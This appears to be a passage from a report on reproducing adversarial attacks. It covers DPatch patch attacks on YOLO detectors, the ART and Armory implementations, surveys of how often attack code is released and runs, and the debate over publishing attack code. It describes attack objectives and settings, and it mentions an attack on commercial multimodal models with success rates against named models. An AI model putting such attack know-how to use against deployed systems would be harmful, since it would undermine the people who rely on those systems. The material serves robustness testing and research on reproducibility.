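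They first compared the attacks without clipping, using a 120-by-120 patch fixed in the top left corner. They then clipped both patches and placed them at random positions, with small random rotations, sizes from 80 to 120 pixels and brightness from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original. The table gives mAP (in percent) on the full validation set at each confidence threshold.

| Attack | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
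|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, unclipped | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter's update, unclipped | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, clipped | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's update, clipped | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

At the lowest threshold, the clipped DPatch removed 29% of the detector's mAP and Lee and Kolter's update removed 75%. Lee and Kolter describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image. Their conclusion that YOLOv3 falls "from 55.4 to single digit mAP" is true of their attack without clipping. With clipping, mAP falls from 55.4 to 13.8 at one threshold and from 40.9 to 7.2 at another, so the quoted drop combines the starting value from the first with the final value from the second.

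They also printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam running YOLOv3. The patch suppressed detections, including those of moving objects, but had less effect on objects further away. They give no success rate for this test.

*DPatch* describes an objective in equation 2 that raises the detector's loss on the true classes and boxes. Lee and Kolter's update uses the same objective, apart from the extra transformations, though they present it as a simpler alternative to DPatch. A reader who implemented the equation would have written something close to Lee and Kolter's attack and called it DPatch, while one who implemented the training section would have written the attack that left mAP at 39.6. Both would have followed the paper, but the same detector would have looked badly broken under the first attack and fairly robust under the second.

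However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rule. Lee and Kolter's update uses the sign of the gradient, while their DPatch uses the gradient itself, so the same step size of 0.1 changes the patch very differently in the two attacks. They say that lower step sizes, restarts and other tuning did not help DPatch, but they report no run that combines DPatch's loss with signed steps. They also do not say which target label they used for the untargeted DPatch. If they took the DPatch paper's 0 literally and used the usual YOLO numbering of COCO, where 0 is person, they ran a targeted attack for the person class. The target class made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' own DPatch results.

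The effect of clipping is uncertain for a different reason. The mAP under DPatch rose from 9.21 to 39.6 between the two experiments, but the second experiment added random positions and other transformations along with clipping. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' results for fixed and random positions suggest that random placement alone makes the attack considerably harder. Comparing the two attacks within each experiment is more reliable because both faced the same conditions, and Lee and Kolter's update was much more effective both times.

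Lee and Kolter attribute DPatch's weakness to how YOLO assigns loss to grid cells. A target box counts mainly towards the loss of the cell at its centre. With rule A, the only target is the patch, so the loss depends mostly on whether one cell reports the patch correctly. Once it does, also finding every real object adds little to the loss, except perhaps through the objectness scores. The loss can therefore fall while the detector still works almost normally, and they often saw it detect the patch with high confidence and still find everything else. With rule B, every real object contributes to the loss, which grows most when the detector misses all of them.

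This plausibly explains why rule A is weaker in general, but Lee and Kolter only suspect it and do not test it. It also doesn't explain why rule A should work fairly well without clipping. One possible reason is that extreme pixel values disrupt the network's features across the whole image, regardless of the loss being optimized. The remaining penalty on objectness may also matter more than Lee and Kolter suggest, since Pavlitskaya and colleagues found objectness the most useful part of the loss to attack. If so, the strength of a ported rule A would vary with the weight that the YOLO implementation gives to objectness, and a programmer would have no reason to check that weight.

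Lee and Kolter consider their unclipped DPatch results mostly consistent with the original. For the original's mAP against YOLOv2, they cite 3.4, the average of the class scores, instead of the printed 0.00. The agreement is loose, because their DPatch settled at roughly 3 on the part of the validation set used during training but scored 9.21 on the full set, and their patch had nine times the area of Liu and colleagues' default.

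### DPatch and RobustDPatch in ART

Most testers would rather call a library than write the loop themselves. HEART's *Overview* of adversarial patches recommends using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) or HEART first, and the authors' code second, to avoid implementation errors. ART has two versions of the attack, `DPatch` and `RobustDPatch`. The table compares their documented defaults with the two papers.

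| | Liu and colleagues | Lee and Kolter, clipped | ART `DPatch` | ART `RobustDPatch` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 40 × 40 | 80 to 120 pixels wide | 40 × 40 | 40 × 40 |
| Iterations | about 200,000 | 300,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Step size | not given | 0.1, shrinking | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Signed gradient | not given | yes | not documented | yes |
| Random changes | position, in one variant | position, rotation, size, brightness | position, if the user supplies a mask | none by default |
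| Clipping | not mentioned | to 0–1 | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The patch size is the only setting that ART clearly takes from Liu and colleagues. ART defaults to 500 iterations, 1/400 as many as they used. Its large steps partly make up for this, since 500 signed steps of 5 could move a pixel across the 0–255 range almost ten times, but a patch that has to work on thousands of images probably needs more iterations. The defaults seem to be placeholders that let the program run quickly.

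ART's `DPatch` takes each image's true boxes and labels for the untargeted attack, and a target label for the targeted attack. This interface suggests that ART uses equation 2 for the untargeted patch, which would make its version different from the DPatch that Lee and Kolter tested. The documentation doesn't mention that the paper also describes another rule.

The documentation describes `RobustDPatch` as "a particular variation of the DPatch attack" that follows Lee and Kolter in using signed gradients and random transformations. ART can crop the image, rotate it by multiples of 90 degrees and change its brightness, whereas Lee and Kolter rotated the patch by a few degrees, resized it, moved it around and changed the brightness of the patch alone. By default, ART applies none of the transformations meant to make the patch robust: the crop is zero, the brightness factor is fixed at 1, and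 the only rotation is 0 degrees. The patch also stays in the top left corner.

The documentation could also mislead a user about the labels. It calls them "target labels", but the attack is untargeted by default, and Lee and Kolter's untargeted rule uses the true labels. A user who supplied a target class and kept the default would probably push the detector away from that class.

The main fault that Lee and Kolter found in the original DPatch concerned clipping, yet neither entry mentions it. The two DPatch classes lack the setting for permitted pixel values that ART's NumPy version of the classifier patch has, though they may still clip to limits stored with the detector. A user can check by training a patch and looking at its smallest and largest values.

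A tester who uses a library avoids many mistakes with gradients and box formats. The library's developers have also made the choices that the paper doesn't specify, so a report that names "DPatch (ART)" without the settings leaves readers almost as uncertain as the paper did.

### A small drop in mAP on simulated streets

Armory, a platform for testing models and defences against standard attacks, has published results for an attack called Robust DPatch in its *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*. The attack has the same parameter names as ART's version and presumably builds on it. Armory tested it on 31 development images from CARLA, a driving simulator, using a detector with and without JPEG compression as a defence. With a step size of 0.002 and 2,000 iterations, the patch lowered mAP from 0.76 to 0.68 on the undefended detector and from 0.72 to 0.66 on the defended one.

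A drop of 0.08 on its own could have several explanations. The detector might be hard to fool, the attack might be weak, its settings might not suit the task, the code might contain an error, or rendering the patch in the scene might remove much of its effect. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark that applies patches to over 14,000 traffic signs with realistic lighting and geometry, found that success in simpler digital simulations does not predict success under those conditions. With only 31 images, a few objects can also change the score noticeably.

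Armory's other results narrow this down because the same tests include a second attack, Adversarial Patch. The table shows mAP for undefended detectors on ordinary colour images. The newer street results come from a later Armory release.

| Development scenes | Images | No patch | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, version 0.15.2 | 31 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Street, version 0.18.1 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
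| Overhead, version 0.16.6 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

In the later street test, Adversarial Patch cut the detector's score to almost zero, and the detector missed 95% of the objects. The detector was therefore not robust to patches, and Robust DPatch did so little because of the attack itself or its settings, not because of the rendering or the small number of images. A tester who had run only Robust DPatch would have seen the detector keep about 88% of its mAP.

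The results for Adversarial Patch also show how much the settings can matter. Between the two street tests, its developers switched to the Adam optimiser, raised the step size from 0.003 to 0.05 and halved the iterations to 500. mAP under attack fell from 0.54 to 0.01, though the comparison is not exact because the images and the clean score also changed a little. Robust DPatch kept the same step size and number of iterations throughout, so these tables don't show whether similar tuning would have helped it as much.

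Robust DPatch was also the weaker attack in two other Armory tests. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, where the patch has to make a detector report a chosen object, Robust DPatch succeeded on 56% of 100 test samples, while another attack, Masked PGD, succeeded on 99%. Robust DPatch did slightly better with a defence in place, at 61%. That difference may be noise, but an attack close to the worst case would have little room to do better against a defended model. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which test the tracking of several objects through a video, Robust DPatch lowered the combined tracking score from 0.55 to 0.48, while Adversarial Patch lowered it to 0.32.

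The size of the drop can also depend on the scenes. Armory's later release has two test sets of 25 street images each, and the detector starts at an mAP of 0.74 on both. With the same step size and number of iterations, Robust DPatch lowered it to 0.63 on one set and 0.32 on the other. On the set with the larger drop, the detector still found 78% of the real objects, down from 80%. Its mAP fell because false boxes rose from 3.6 to 30.3 per image. mAP alone would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know whether a car would still detect pedestrians.

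### Checks that catch a broken port

Before moving to a new model, the port should reproduce a published result. For DPatch, the obvious setting is YOLOv2 on Pascal VOC 2007. If the detector does not score about 65.7% without a patch, the weights, image scaling or scoring code differ from the original, and results with a patch will not be comparable. This setting is hard to run because the *DPatch* README requires old software. Lee and Kolter's setting is a good substitute because they state the detector, image size, step size, restarts and thresholds. A port of rule B with clipping should lower YOLOv3's score from about 55 to about 14.

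Next, the programmer should confirm that the attack has a gradient to follow. HEART advises checking the inputs and outputs of the model and the attack, then that the gradients are not zero, and then that the loss moves in the right direction on several single images. shok records diagnostics at every update, including the size of the gradient, the number of patch values with a nonzero gradient, and the average change in the patch. If the average change is close to half the pixel range at every update, the step size is on the wrong scale.

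The loss must move in the expected direction, but that alone doesn't show that the attack works. Lee and Kolter observed that under rule A, the loss can fall while the detector keeps finding the real objects. Plotting the number of correct detections beside the loss can reveal this. If the loss falls but the number of correct detections doesn't, the program may be faithfully reproducing a weak attack.

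The programmer should then check that the attack succeeds without its limits, as Carlini and colleagues advise for attacks in general. For a patch, this means allowing any pixel value and training for longer. The patch should stay its normal size, because even a blank sheet covering the whole image would hide every object. If the unlimited patch fails, the likely cause is a fault in the loss, the gradient or the pasting. If it succeeds but a patch with clipped pixel values fails, the code may still be correct, since Lee and Kolter got roughly that result with DPatch.

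A plain patch of the same size and position provides a baseline. Pavlitskaya and colleagues count an object as suppressed only if the detector finds it with a white patch in the image but misses it with the adversarial one. This control matters most for large patches near the middle of the picture, which may simply cover the objects, according to HEART's tutorial. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also trained ten patches with identical settings and different random seeds, and ASR varied by up to 3.75%. If a port's ASR differs from the published figure by less than that, it has probably reproduced the result.

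A correct port of rule A could pass all these checks and still make a detector look much stronger than it is. Switching to rule B means changing the target and one sign, so a tester can train a patch with each rule and report the lower mAP.

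## How often attack code is missing, and why

DPatch has public code for one of its two detectors, and that code probably needs repairs before it will run. It is hard to tell whether this is better or worse than usual for an attack paper, because most counts of research code cover machine learning or computer security in general. The two most thorough counts come from a group centred on the University of Florida, which tried to run the code as well as find it.

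### What happened when people ran the code

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined machine-learning papers published from 2013 to 2022 at the four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). Two reviewers went through each year's papers, and 744 papers met the criteria. The team looked for code in the papers, on the authors' websites and through web searches. They allowed an hour to set up each program and ten hours to train a model, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

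Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, did a similar study of 2,009 papers on all security topics, published at ACSAC, AsiaCCS, EuroS&P and WiSec from 2013 to 2023. The table lists each kind of failure separately. Below the row for materials found, percentages are of the materials the teams tried to run.

| | Leading conferences, machine learning only | Applied conferences, all topics |
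|---|---|---|
| Papers | 744 | 2,009 |
| Code or other materials found | 298 (40%) | 579 (29%) |
| Dead link | not reported | 56 links |
| Does not run | 166 (56%) | 51% |
| Needs special hardware, a licence or over ten hours | not reported | 14% |
| Runs, but lacks arguments, files or outputs | 66 (22%) | not reported |
| Runs, but gives other numbers | 11 (4%) | not reported |
| Runs and gives the paper's results | 59 (20%) | 78 papers (see below) |

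The outcomes in the middle column add up to 302 instead of 298, because of a small inconsistency in the published charts. About 8% of all 744 papers had code that reproduced the results. The corresponding figure for the applied conferences is 3.9%, or 78 papers, by a less strict standard. It counts papers whose materials ran and were designed to regenerate the results, and it is unclear whether all 78 produced matching numbers.

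Results that differed from the paper's were the rarest problem at the leading conferences. Only 70 programs got far enough for their results to be compared with the paper's, and 59 (84%) matched. Most of the other programs failed much earlier. Authors had often left out package versions or files that the program needed. One repository held more than 70 files with no instructions, and its main file was commented out. Another program was meant to show a performance gain but printed only "DONE!". Only 28% of the repositories worked without repairs.

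The two surveys also defined missing code differently. The 2023 team searched beyond the paper, and in one case found the link only in a Twitter thread. The 2025 team required a link in the paper but accepted data without code. DPatch would count as a paper without materials under the 2025 rule, since its workshop text doesn't link to the repository. The gap between 40% and 29% therefore doesn't show that authors at applied conferences share less.

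The amount of code counted as missing also depends on the date of the count. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) looked at seven papers on detecting AI-generated images and found usable code for five, only training code for one and no code for one. Some authors had at first released only part of their code and added the rest after other researchers asked for it, so a survey made a few months earlier could have recorded those papers as incomplete.

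Both large surveys also average over a decade in which sharing habits changed. At the applied conferences, the share of papers with materials rose from 3.3% in 2013 to 50.2% in 2023, which still left about half of the 2023 papers with nothing to run. The share with materials that ran rose from 0.8% to 21.0%. Some of this second increase may be due to the programs' age, because those from 2023 had had less time to stop working when the team tested them.

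### How far the counts apply to attacks

Neither survey reports attack papers separately. The 2023 sample includes only papers that train a model on data and report a new score for it. Among these are papers on password guessing and detecting violations of privacy law, as well as some attacks on models. The sample may exclude attacks that use only existing trained networks, such as DPatch. Olszewski and colleagues published their list of papers with the outcome for each, so someone could pick out the attacks and count them.

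The machine-learning papers in the 2025 survey give similar results to the 2023 sample. Of 324 papers, 115 (about 35%) had materials, and 39% of those materials ran, compared with 44% at the leading conferences. The pattern is therefore not limited to one set of conferences, but this group also mixes attacks with other uses of machine learning.

*SoK* (2022), a review of research on the security of AI in self-driving cars, mostly covers attacks (86% of the work). It searched each paper and the internet for code, and found it for 7 of 34 papers from security conferences (21%), including only 1 of the 12 on attacks against a car's sensors. It found code for over 50% of papers from computer vision and machine-learning conferences.

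These samples are small, and one more release among the sensor attacks would have doubled their rate, so the comparison between fields is more informative. About half of the security-conference papers on speech and speaker recognition released code, roughly the same share as at vision and machine-learning conferences. The review attributes the difference to equipment. Attacks on speech recognition mostly use sound, which researchers can create and test on a computer, whereas attacks on a car's sensors often need custom hardware. A purely digital attack on images, such as DPatch, is more like the speech attacks, so the 1-in-12 figure is probably too low for it.

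*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can break published defences, so it needed defence code that worked. It started with 211 papers that had public code and ended with 40 reproducible repositories. That 19% is almost the same as the share of programs that reproduced their papers' results in the 2023 survey. However, it doesn't show how often attack code fails, because the repositories contained defences and were being selected as test cases.

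The available counts allow only a rough estimate. Probably about half of new digital attacks published at machine-learning conferences have public code, and that code may well not run a few years later. Most physical attacks seem to have no public code.

### What artifact evaluation has changed

In 2020, USENIX Security set up a committee to evaluate artifacts and award badges, and 38 of the 40 submissions passed. In 2022, authors submitted materials for 114 papers. The committee judged 107 available and 98 functional, and reproduced the results of 65.

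Olszewski and colleagues tested whether code became more common at the leading conferences from 2020 onwards and found no statistically significant change (p = 0.068). This is only weak evidence that committees make no difference, because the test seems to combine all four conferences, and only USENIX Security had a committee during those years. The test also covers only whether code was available, not whether it worked. At USENIX Security, code that had gone through the committee worked more often than code that had not, but there were too few papers for a statistical test.

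The 2025 survey had more data, because ACSAC and WiSec had both set up committees in 2017. At ACSAC, materials that went through the committee were an estimated 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than those that did not. At WiSec, the estimate ranged from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so there was no clear effect. Olszewski and colleagues think the committees' procedures explain the difference. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month working with authors, who can fix problems and resubmit, while WiSec's reviewers test what they receive and report the result.

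That explanation is reasonable, but some of ACSAC's advantage may come from selection, because authors choose whether to submit for evaluation and those with working code have more reason to do so. Assigning papers to evaluation at random would separate the two effects.

A badge also describes the code on the day someone tested it. Of the 22 sets of materials with the highest badge at ACSAC and WiSec, about two thirds still ran, roughly half without any edits, and about a quarter did not run. The rest needed hardware or software that the team lacked. One paper held all three badges although its online materials contained only supplementary figures, and another had an "available" badge and a link to an empty repository. One badge was too low, since the team reproduced all the claims of a paper that had only a "functional" badge. A badge is useful evidence about an attack's code, but a tester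 still needs to run the code.

### Rules that encourage code, and promises to release it

The surveys counted how often code was available but did not ask authors why it was missing, so the reasons have to come from conference rules, what authors wrote and the problems testers had.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist, which *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) reprints. The guidelines encourage authors to release code, but state that "Papers cannot be rejected simply for not including code" unless the code is the main contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors must offer some reasonable way to reproduce their work, but for a new algorithm a clear description is enough. An attack is usually a new algorithm, so its authors can meet the requirement without releasing code. The leading security conferences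 did not require artifact evaluation either, according to the 2023 survey.

It is well documented that authors can publish attacks without code, but how much code a strict rule would add is unknown. Even if a conference required a repository, authors could submit code that does not run.

Many authors promise to release code later. In *Frame the adversary*, which presents a new attack on image classifiers, Kouni and colleagues answered "Yes" to the checklist question on whether the paper provides open access to its data and code, with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. They explained that they would link to a public repository upon acceptance. A count of available code based on checklist answers would include this paper, even though readers had nothing to download at that point.

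Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) make a similar promise in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which presents an attack on commercial models that read images. They describe an unusually complete package, with settings for every table, a list of random seeds, a script to regenerate each set of results, and their own reproduction of the strongest earlier attack, which they use as a baseline. Reviewers had access to an anonymous copy, but the public release was to wait for acceptance. The exact software list is in the package, so until the release, readers know only that the experiments used the latest stable version of PyTorch at the time of submission.

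A web search in early December 2026 found no public repository for either attack. Search indexes can lag by months, so either group may already have released the code it promised.

One practical reason for such delays is that many conferences hide authors' identities from reviewers, and a public repository can reveal them. An anonymous copy solves this problem for reviewers but does not help someone who reads the preprint and wants to test a model that week. Anonymity also does not explain delays after publication. In the 2023 survey, about 1% of papers promised future code or linked to an empty repository, in some cases years after they appeared. The 2025 team found a repository with the notice "Instructions are coming soon" that nobody had edited since 2020.

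Other attack papers have code ready when they appear. The abstract of *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) links to public code for its image attack. Delayed release is documented, but these examples cannot show how common it is or how often authors break promises to release code.

### Page limits, upkeep, employers and equipment

Page limits, which Carlini and colleagues blame for missing detail, are a weaker explanation for missing code, since a link to a repository takes one line. The NeurIPS checklist also lets authors put experimental details in an appendix or supplement. Even so, 267 of the 744 papers in the 2023 survey did not describe their models' settings, and another 165 described only some of them. The best papers put all the settings in one table, which could often go in an appendix. Page limits probably contribute to these gaps, but none of these surveys measured by how much.

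The lack of reward for maintenance is better supported. After rechecking the badges at USENIX Security, Olszewski and colleagues concluded that there is "no real incentive for any code to be maintained" once a conference has accepted the paper. Grants end, and the students who wrote the code take other jobs. The software it depends on also keeps changing, and some repositories from as late as 2022 needed an outdated version of TensorFlow that the usual installer no longer provided. Links can also fail quickly, since more than half of the repositories behind the 56 dead links in the 2025 survey were from the previous four years.

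This evidence shows that code decays and that authors gain little by repairing it, but not what individual authors were thinking. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, argue that more rigorous software engineering would make machine-learning research easier to reproduce. Pinning the version of every package, or supplying a container of the whole software environment, would prevent many of the failures in the surveys. But a paper's authors have to do this work, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

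Company ownership is a plausible reason for missing code, but there is little direct evidence for it. An employer may own the code or want to use it in a product. Papers with industry ties made up only 6% of the 2023 sample, too few for Olszewski and colleagues to compare them with the rest. Of the 269 papers in the same survey that did not release their data, 243 gave no reason, about 7% cited sensitive data, and 3% cited proprietary data. The reasons for withholding code could be different.

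Equipment is a better documented obstacle, at least for physical attacks. The self-driving review reports it, and the 2025 survey found 57 sets of materials that the team could not run without extra hardware or a licence. Even so, *SoK* describes a group that published the circuit details and procedures for its attack on a car's laser sensor, which allowed others to reproduce the attack and build on it. The review also recommends releasing programs that simulate a sensor attack's effect on the data, which would let testers measure a model's robustness without building the device.

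### The argument over misuse

Authors may also withhold code because others could use it to do harm. With a working program, an attacker doesn't need to understand the paper or know how to write the code. The concern is greatest when the target is already in use. Yuan and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 44.5% of image pairs against GPT-5.4 and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6, both commercial models. Retraining a model usually takes a company longer than fixing a software bug, so a public attack may keep working for a long time. On this view, even a delay of a few months is valuable.

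Kouni and colleagues argue the opposite in their impact statement. They acknowledge that someone could use their attack to compromise vision systems, but think the benefits of open study outweigh that risk because people who build defences need to understand how attacks work. They add that their method gives a more principled account of existing attacks and does not introduce a fundamentally new capability. This last argument would be weaker for an attack that did introduce one.

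Withholding code also makes work for defenders and testers. If twenty laboratories each take two weeks to rebuild an attack to test their models, they spend forty weeks in total and may end up with twenty different attacks. An attacker needs only one version that works. Once anyone publishes a reimplementation, attackers can use it, but testers still have no reference implementation to check it against.

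A faulty rebuild of an attack harms a tester more than an attacker, because the tester may mistake the attack's failure for the model's robustness, while the attacker can try again. Withholding code therefore works best against people who cannot program and does little to stop a capable attacker who has a complete paper. An incomplete paper makes the attack harder to rebuild, both for attackers and for readers who want to check the claims.

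The protection gained by withholding attack code depends on how many would-be attackers could run the code but not write it, and the surveys have no data on that. AI agents that write code from papers could shrink this group. The case for releasing code looks stronger for attacks on research models with fully published equations. A short delay in releasing code for an attack on a commercial system is easier to defend if the company and independent testers get the code in the meantime.

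To reduce harm, the NeurIPS checklist suggests, but does not require, restricting access to models and publishing defences alongside attacks. A separate question about safeguards covers the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, but does not mention attack code. Kouni and colleagues answered that this question did not apply to their paper. Researchers who develop attacks therefore have to decide for themselves whether their code needs restrictions.

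Another compromise is to release code on request, which lets authors ask who wants it and why, but somebody has to keep answering the requests. The 2023 team waited months for access to some repositories, and the 2025 team found one whose contact address no longer existed. A conference or public institute could handle requests for longer than a student can, but it would have to decide who counts as a legitimate tester.

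It is unclear how often researchers withhold code because they fear misuse. Neither of the 2026 attack papers gives this as a reason for delaying release, and both groups plan a full public release. About half of the speech recognition papers came with code, which also suggests that security researchers are not unusually reluctant to share. Fear of misuse is a plausible motive for some authors, but the evidence for poor upkeep and difficult hardware is much stronger.

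## What rebuilding an attack by hand takes

No study seems to have measured how long it takes to rebuild attacks by hand across a sample of papers. The evidence comes from two studies of machine-learning papers in general and a few first-hand accounts, mostly by people who rebuilt an attack or reran robustness software.

### One programmer and 255 papers

The largest record comes from one person, Edward Raff of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports on attempts to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without their authors' code. Raff counted an attempt as successful if the new program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. If the paper ranked its method against others, 90% of the rankings had to agree, and a speed-up had to match the claimed order of magnitude.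 As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, so an attack with a published attack success rate of 99% could have passed at 90%.

By these rules, Raff reproduced 162 papers (63.5%). The true rate may be a little lower, because Raff excluded any paper whose code they had looked at before succeeding, and people are most likely to look when stuck.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten of them were significantly related to success. The table shows five of these.

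| Feature | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed: one | 45 | 100% |
| two or three | 78 | 90% |
| four or five | 57 | 58% |
| six or more | 75 | 19% |
| Settings given: yes | 192 | 72% |
| some | 8 | 38% |
| no | 55 | 38% |
| Program length: up to 500 lines | 103 | 80% |
| 500 to 1,500 lines | 88 | 57% |
| over 1,500 lines | 64 | 47% |
| Pseudocode: none | 79 | 73% |
| terse steps | 57 | 40% |
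| fuller outline | 102 | 66% |
| close to real code | 17 | 82% |
| Authors answered questions: yes | 26 | 85% |
| no | 24 | 4% |

The number of times someone read the paper had the strongest relationship with success, but it is partly a result of the attempt, because people who can't get a method to work go back to the paper. Whether the paper gives its settings is more useful to a tester, who can check for them before starting. *DPatch* gives its number of iterations but not its step size, so it would probably fall in the small "some" group.

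The figures for authors' replies are striking, but Raff wrote to authors about only 50 papers, and these seem to have been harder than average to reproduce. Raff reproduced 46% of them, compared with 68% of the rest. A reply may supply a missing detail or encourage the person to keep trying. Authors may also be more willing to answer questions about work they know is sound.

Papers with released code did slightly better (68% against 59%), but the difference could be due to chance. Releasing code does not necessarily mean that the paper is complete without it.

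Adversarial attacks are not among the sample's topics. Raff reproduced 27 of the 28 deep-learning papers, which is encouraging for rebuilding attacks on neural networks. However, Raff reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a computing cluster. Most of the attempts were for Raff's own software library. Many of the methods were also well known enough to have lecture notes and other explanations, which a tester rebuilding a month-old attack does not have.

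### Months on the calendar

A second study, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020), measured how long the successful attempts took. It used start dates from a reference manager and end dates from the code's history, which gave times for 90 of the 162 papers. The median was 53.5 days, but a few very long attempts raised the mean to 218.8 days. The longest effort in the original study lasted four and a half years, with interruptions.

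These are calendar days, not days of work. The 90 periods add up to about 54 years, but the study spanned only eight years, so Raff must have had six or seven of these papers in progress at once on average. The hours spent on each are unknown.

Survival analysis, a method from medicine, estimates the time until an event and can include cases in which the event has not happened yet. Here the event is a successful reproduction. Raff used the Cox model:

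$$\lambda(t \mid x) = \lambda_0(t)\, \exp(x^\top \beta)$$

The left side is the rate of success at time $t$ for a paper with features $x$ that Raff has not yet reproduced. The baseline rate $\lambda_0(t)$ applies to all papers, and the weights $\beta$ set how much each feature raises or lowers it. A paper that needed one reading had 4.46 times the baseline rate, and one that needed six or more had 0.27 times, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Raff treats these multipliers as changes in the time needed, which is exact only if the baseline rate stays constant.

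Terse step-by-step pseudocode roughly halved the rate, while papers with no pseudocode had nearly double the baseline rate. Raff suggests that authors who omit pseudocode explain the method well in other ways, whereas terse steps make readers go back and forth through the paper. Stating the settings had almost no effect on speed in this model, but a more flexible version based on decision trees ranked it as important.

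Raff had no times for the 93 failures, so he treated each as unfinished after 218.8 days. Using the median instead gave similar results. Raff calls the findings initial evidence because they rest on one person's work and indirect measures of time.

### Three attempts to rebuild an attack

A universal adversarial perturbation is one faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. The program that creates it goes through a set of images. For each image whose label the pattern does not yet change, the program finds a small step towards another class, adds that step to the pattern, and shrinks the pattern if it has grown too large. *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kühne and Tödtli, 2020) rebuilt this attack for the five networks in the original paper.

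Kühne and Tödtli could consult the original authors' code, but some details were still missing. The original paper did not specify the networks' weights, so they used public ones. It also stopped the search at a target error rate and gave no number of passes, so they ran 20, by which point the results had settled. Another setting controls how many of the 1,000 classes the program considers at each step. Considering more classes usually made the attack stronger, but considering all 1,000 would have taken too long. They searched for better settings as far as their computers allowed.

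The table gives the fooling rate (the percentage of images whose label the pattern changes) when the pattern is built and tested on the same network.

| | VGG-F | Inception | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 94 | 79 | 78 | 78 | 84 |
| Rebuilt | 90 | 82 | 59 | 54 | 73 |

Kühne and Tödtli's patterns had the same fine green and magenta lines as the published ones, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from settings and not from a basic mistake. The resemblance suggests that the search worked in broadly the right way, but it cannot rule out an error in the pattern's strength. Their pseudocode may contain such an error, because it scales the pattern to the square root of the size limit, about 3.2, while the caption gives the limit itself, 10. If the program followed the pseudocode, its patterns were too faint, although the high score on Inception counts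 against that. The pseudocode more likely has a misprint, but someone rebuilding the attack from it would get a weaker attack.

A student group fell much further short of the original results with a different attack. In *Reproduction of Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, den Haan, He and colleagues wrote all the code from scratch for three small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The attack shifts each pixel slightly, instead of changing its colour, and adjusts the shifts until the network misreads the digit. The original paper reports success rates of about 99%, but the students' untargeted attack succeeded on 17.85% of images for the first network and on fewer for the other two.

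The paper did not describe how to train the networks, but the students' guesses gave almost the same accuracy as the original. Their guesses about the attack were far less successful. They had to choose the starting shifts and the optimiser settings, and tried several values for each, including zero, random and Gaussian starting shifts. It was also unclear whether the published rate was for targeted or untargeted attacks.

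They suggest that their test set may explain part of the gap. A full targeted test needs 90,000 attacks, because each of the 10,000 digits has nine possible wrong answers, and they could run only one randomly chosen target per digit. But a random sample of 10,000 gives the success rate to within about one percentage point, so sampling cannot explain an 80-point gap. The optimiser, the starting shifts or a bug are more likely causes. They also found another public rebuild, which reached 38.0%, so the two rebuilds differed by 20 points and both fell far short of the paper's success rate.

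A third attempt succeeded by an easier standard, since it showed that the attack can work but not that it works as often as published. Singh's *Synthesizing robust adversarial examples*, an entry in a 2018 reproducibility challenge, rebuilt an attack whose images keep fooling a classifier after rotation and similar changes. Singh reports confirming the original paper's claim for flat images. The summary gives results for one image made with the rebuilt attack, a cat altered to pass as guacamole, but no success rate. Singh also tried that image on another copy of the Inception network, which classified it as "flatworm".

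None of the three accounts says how many hours the work took.

### Rerunning code that already exists

Having the original code removes the need to interpret the paper, but running it can take other work. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) tried to reproduce results from VeriGauge, a toolkit for certified robustness, which tries to prove that no change to an input within a given size can alter a model's answer. VeriGauge is not an attack, but it depends on similar software.

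The installation script pointed to outdated packages, which the team had to find by hand. The code needed TensorFlow 1, which does not run on Python 3.8 or later, so they installed Python 3.7 alongside the system's own version. Their new graphics card, an RTX 4090, did not work with the old software, so they obtained an older computer with a GTX 1080, the card used in the original tests. The program then ran out of memory. After they added 64 GB of disk space as overflow memory, it tried to use 18.5 GB on a graphics card with 8 GB.

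Some of the work may have been unnecessary. The team repaired the package cdd, which their reference list describes as a tool for moving between folders. The toolkit probably needed pycddlib, a geometry library that programs import as `cdd`. Their final list of packages also includes pycddlib. A missing or ambiguous package name can waste time even when the fix appears to work.

Sixteen of the tests "more or less" ran. Moulton and colleagues compared five results with the published figures and found gaps of between 0 and 7.87 percentage points. In the largest, they got 28.00% where the published figure was 35.87%. They regard the larger gaps as evidence of poor reproducibility. However, all five of their results are whole percentages, as they would be if each test had used 100 images. With so few images, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. The figures also measure accuracy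 on unaltered images, so they do not test the robustness guarantees that VeriGauge is meant to compute.

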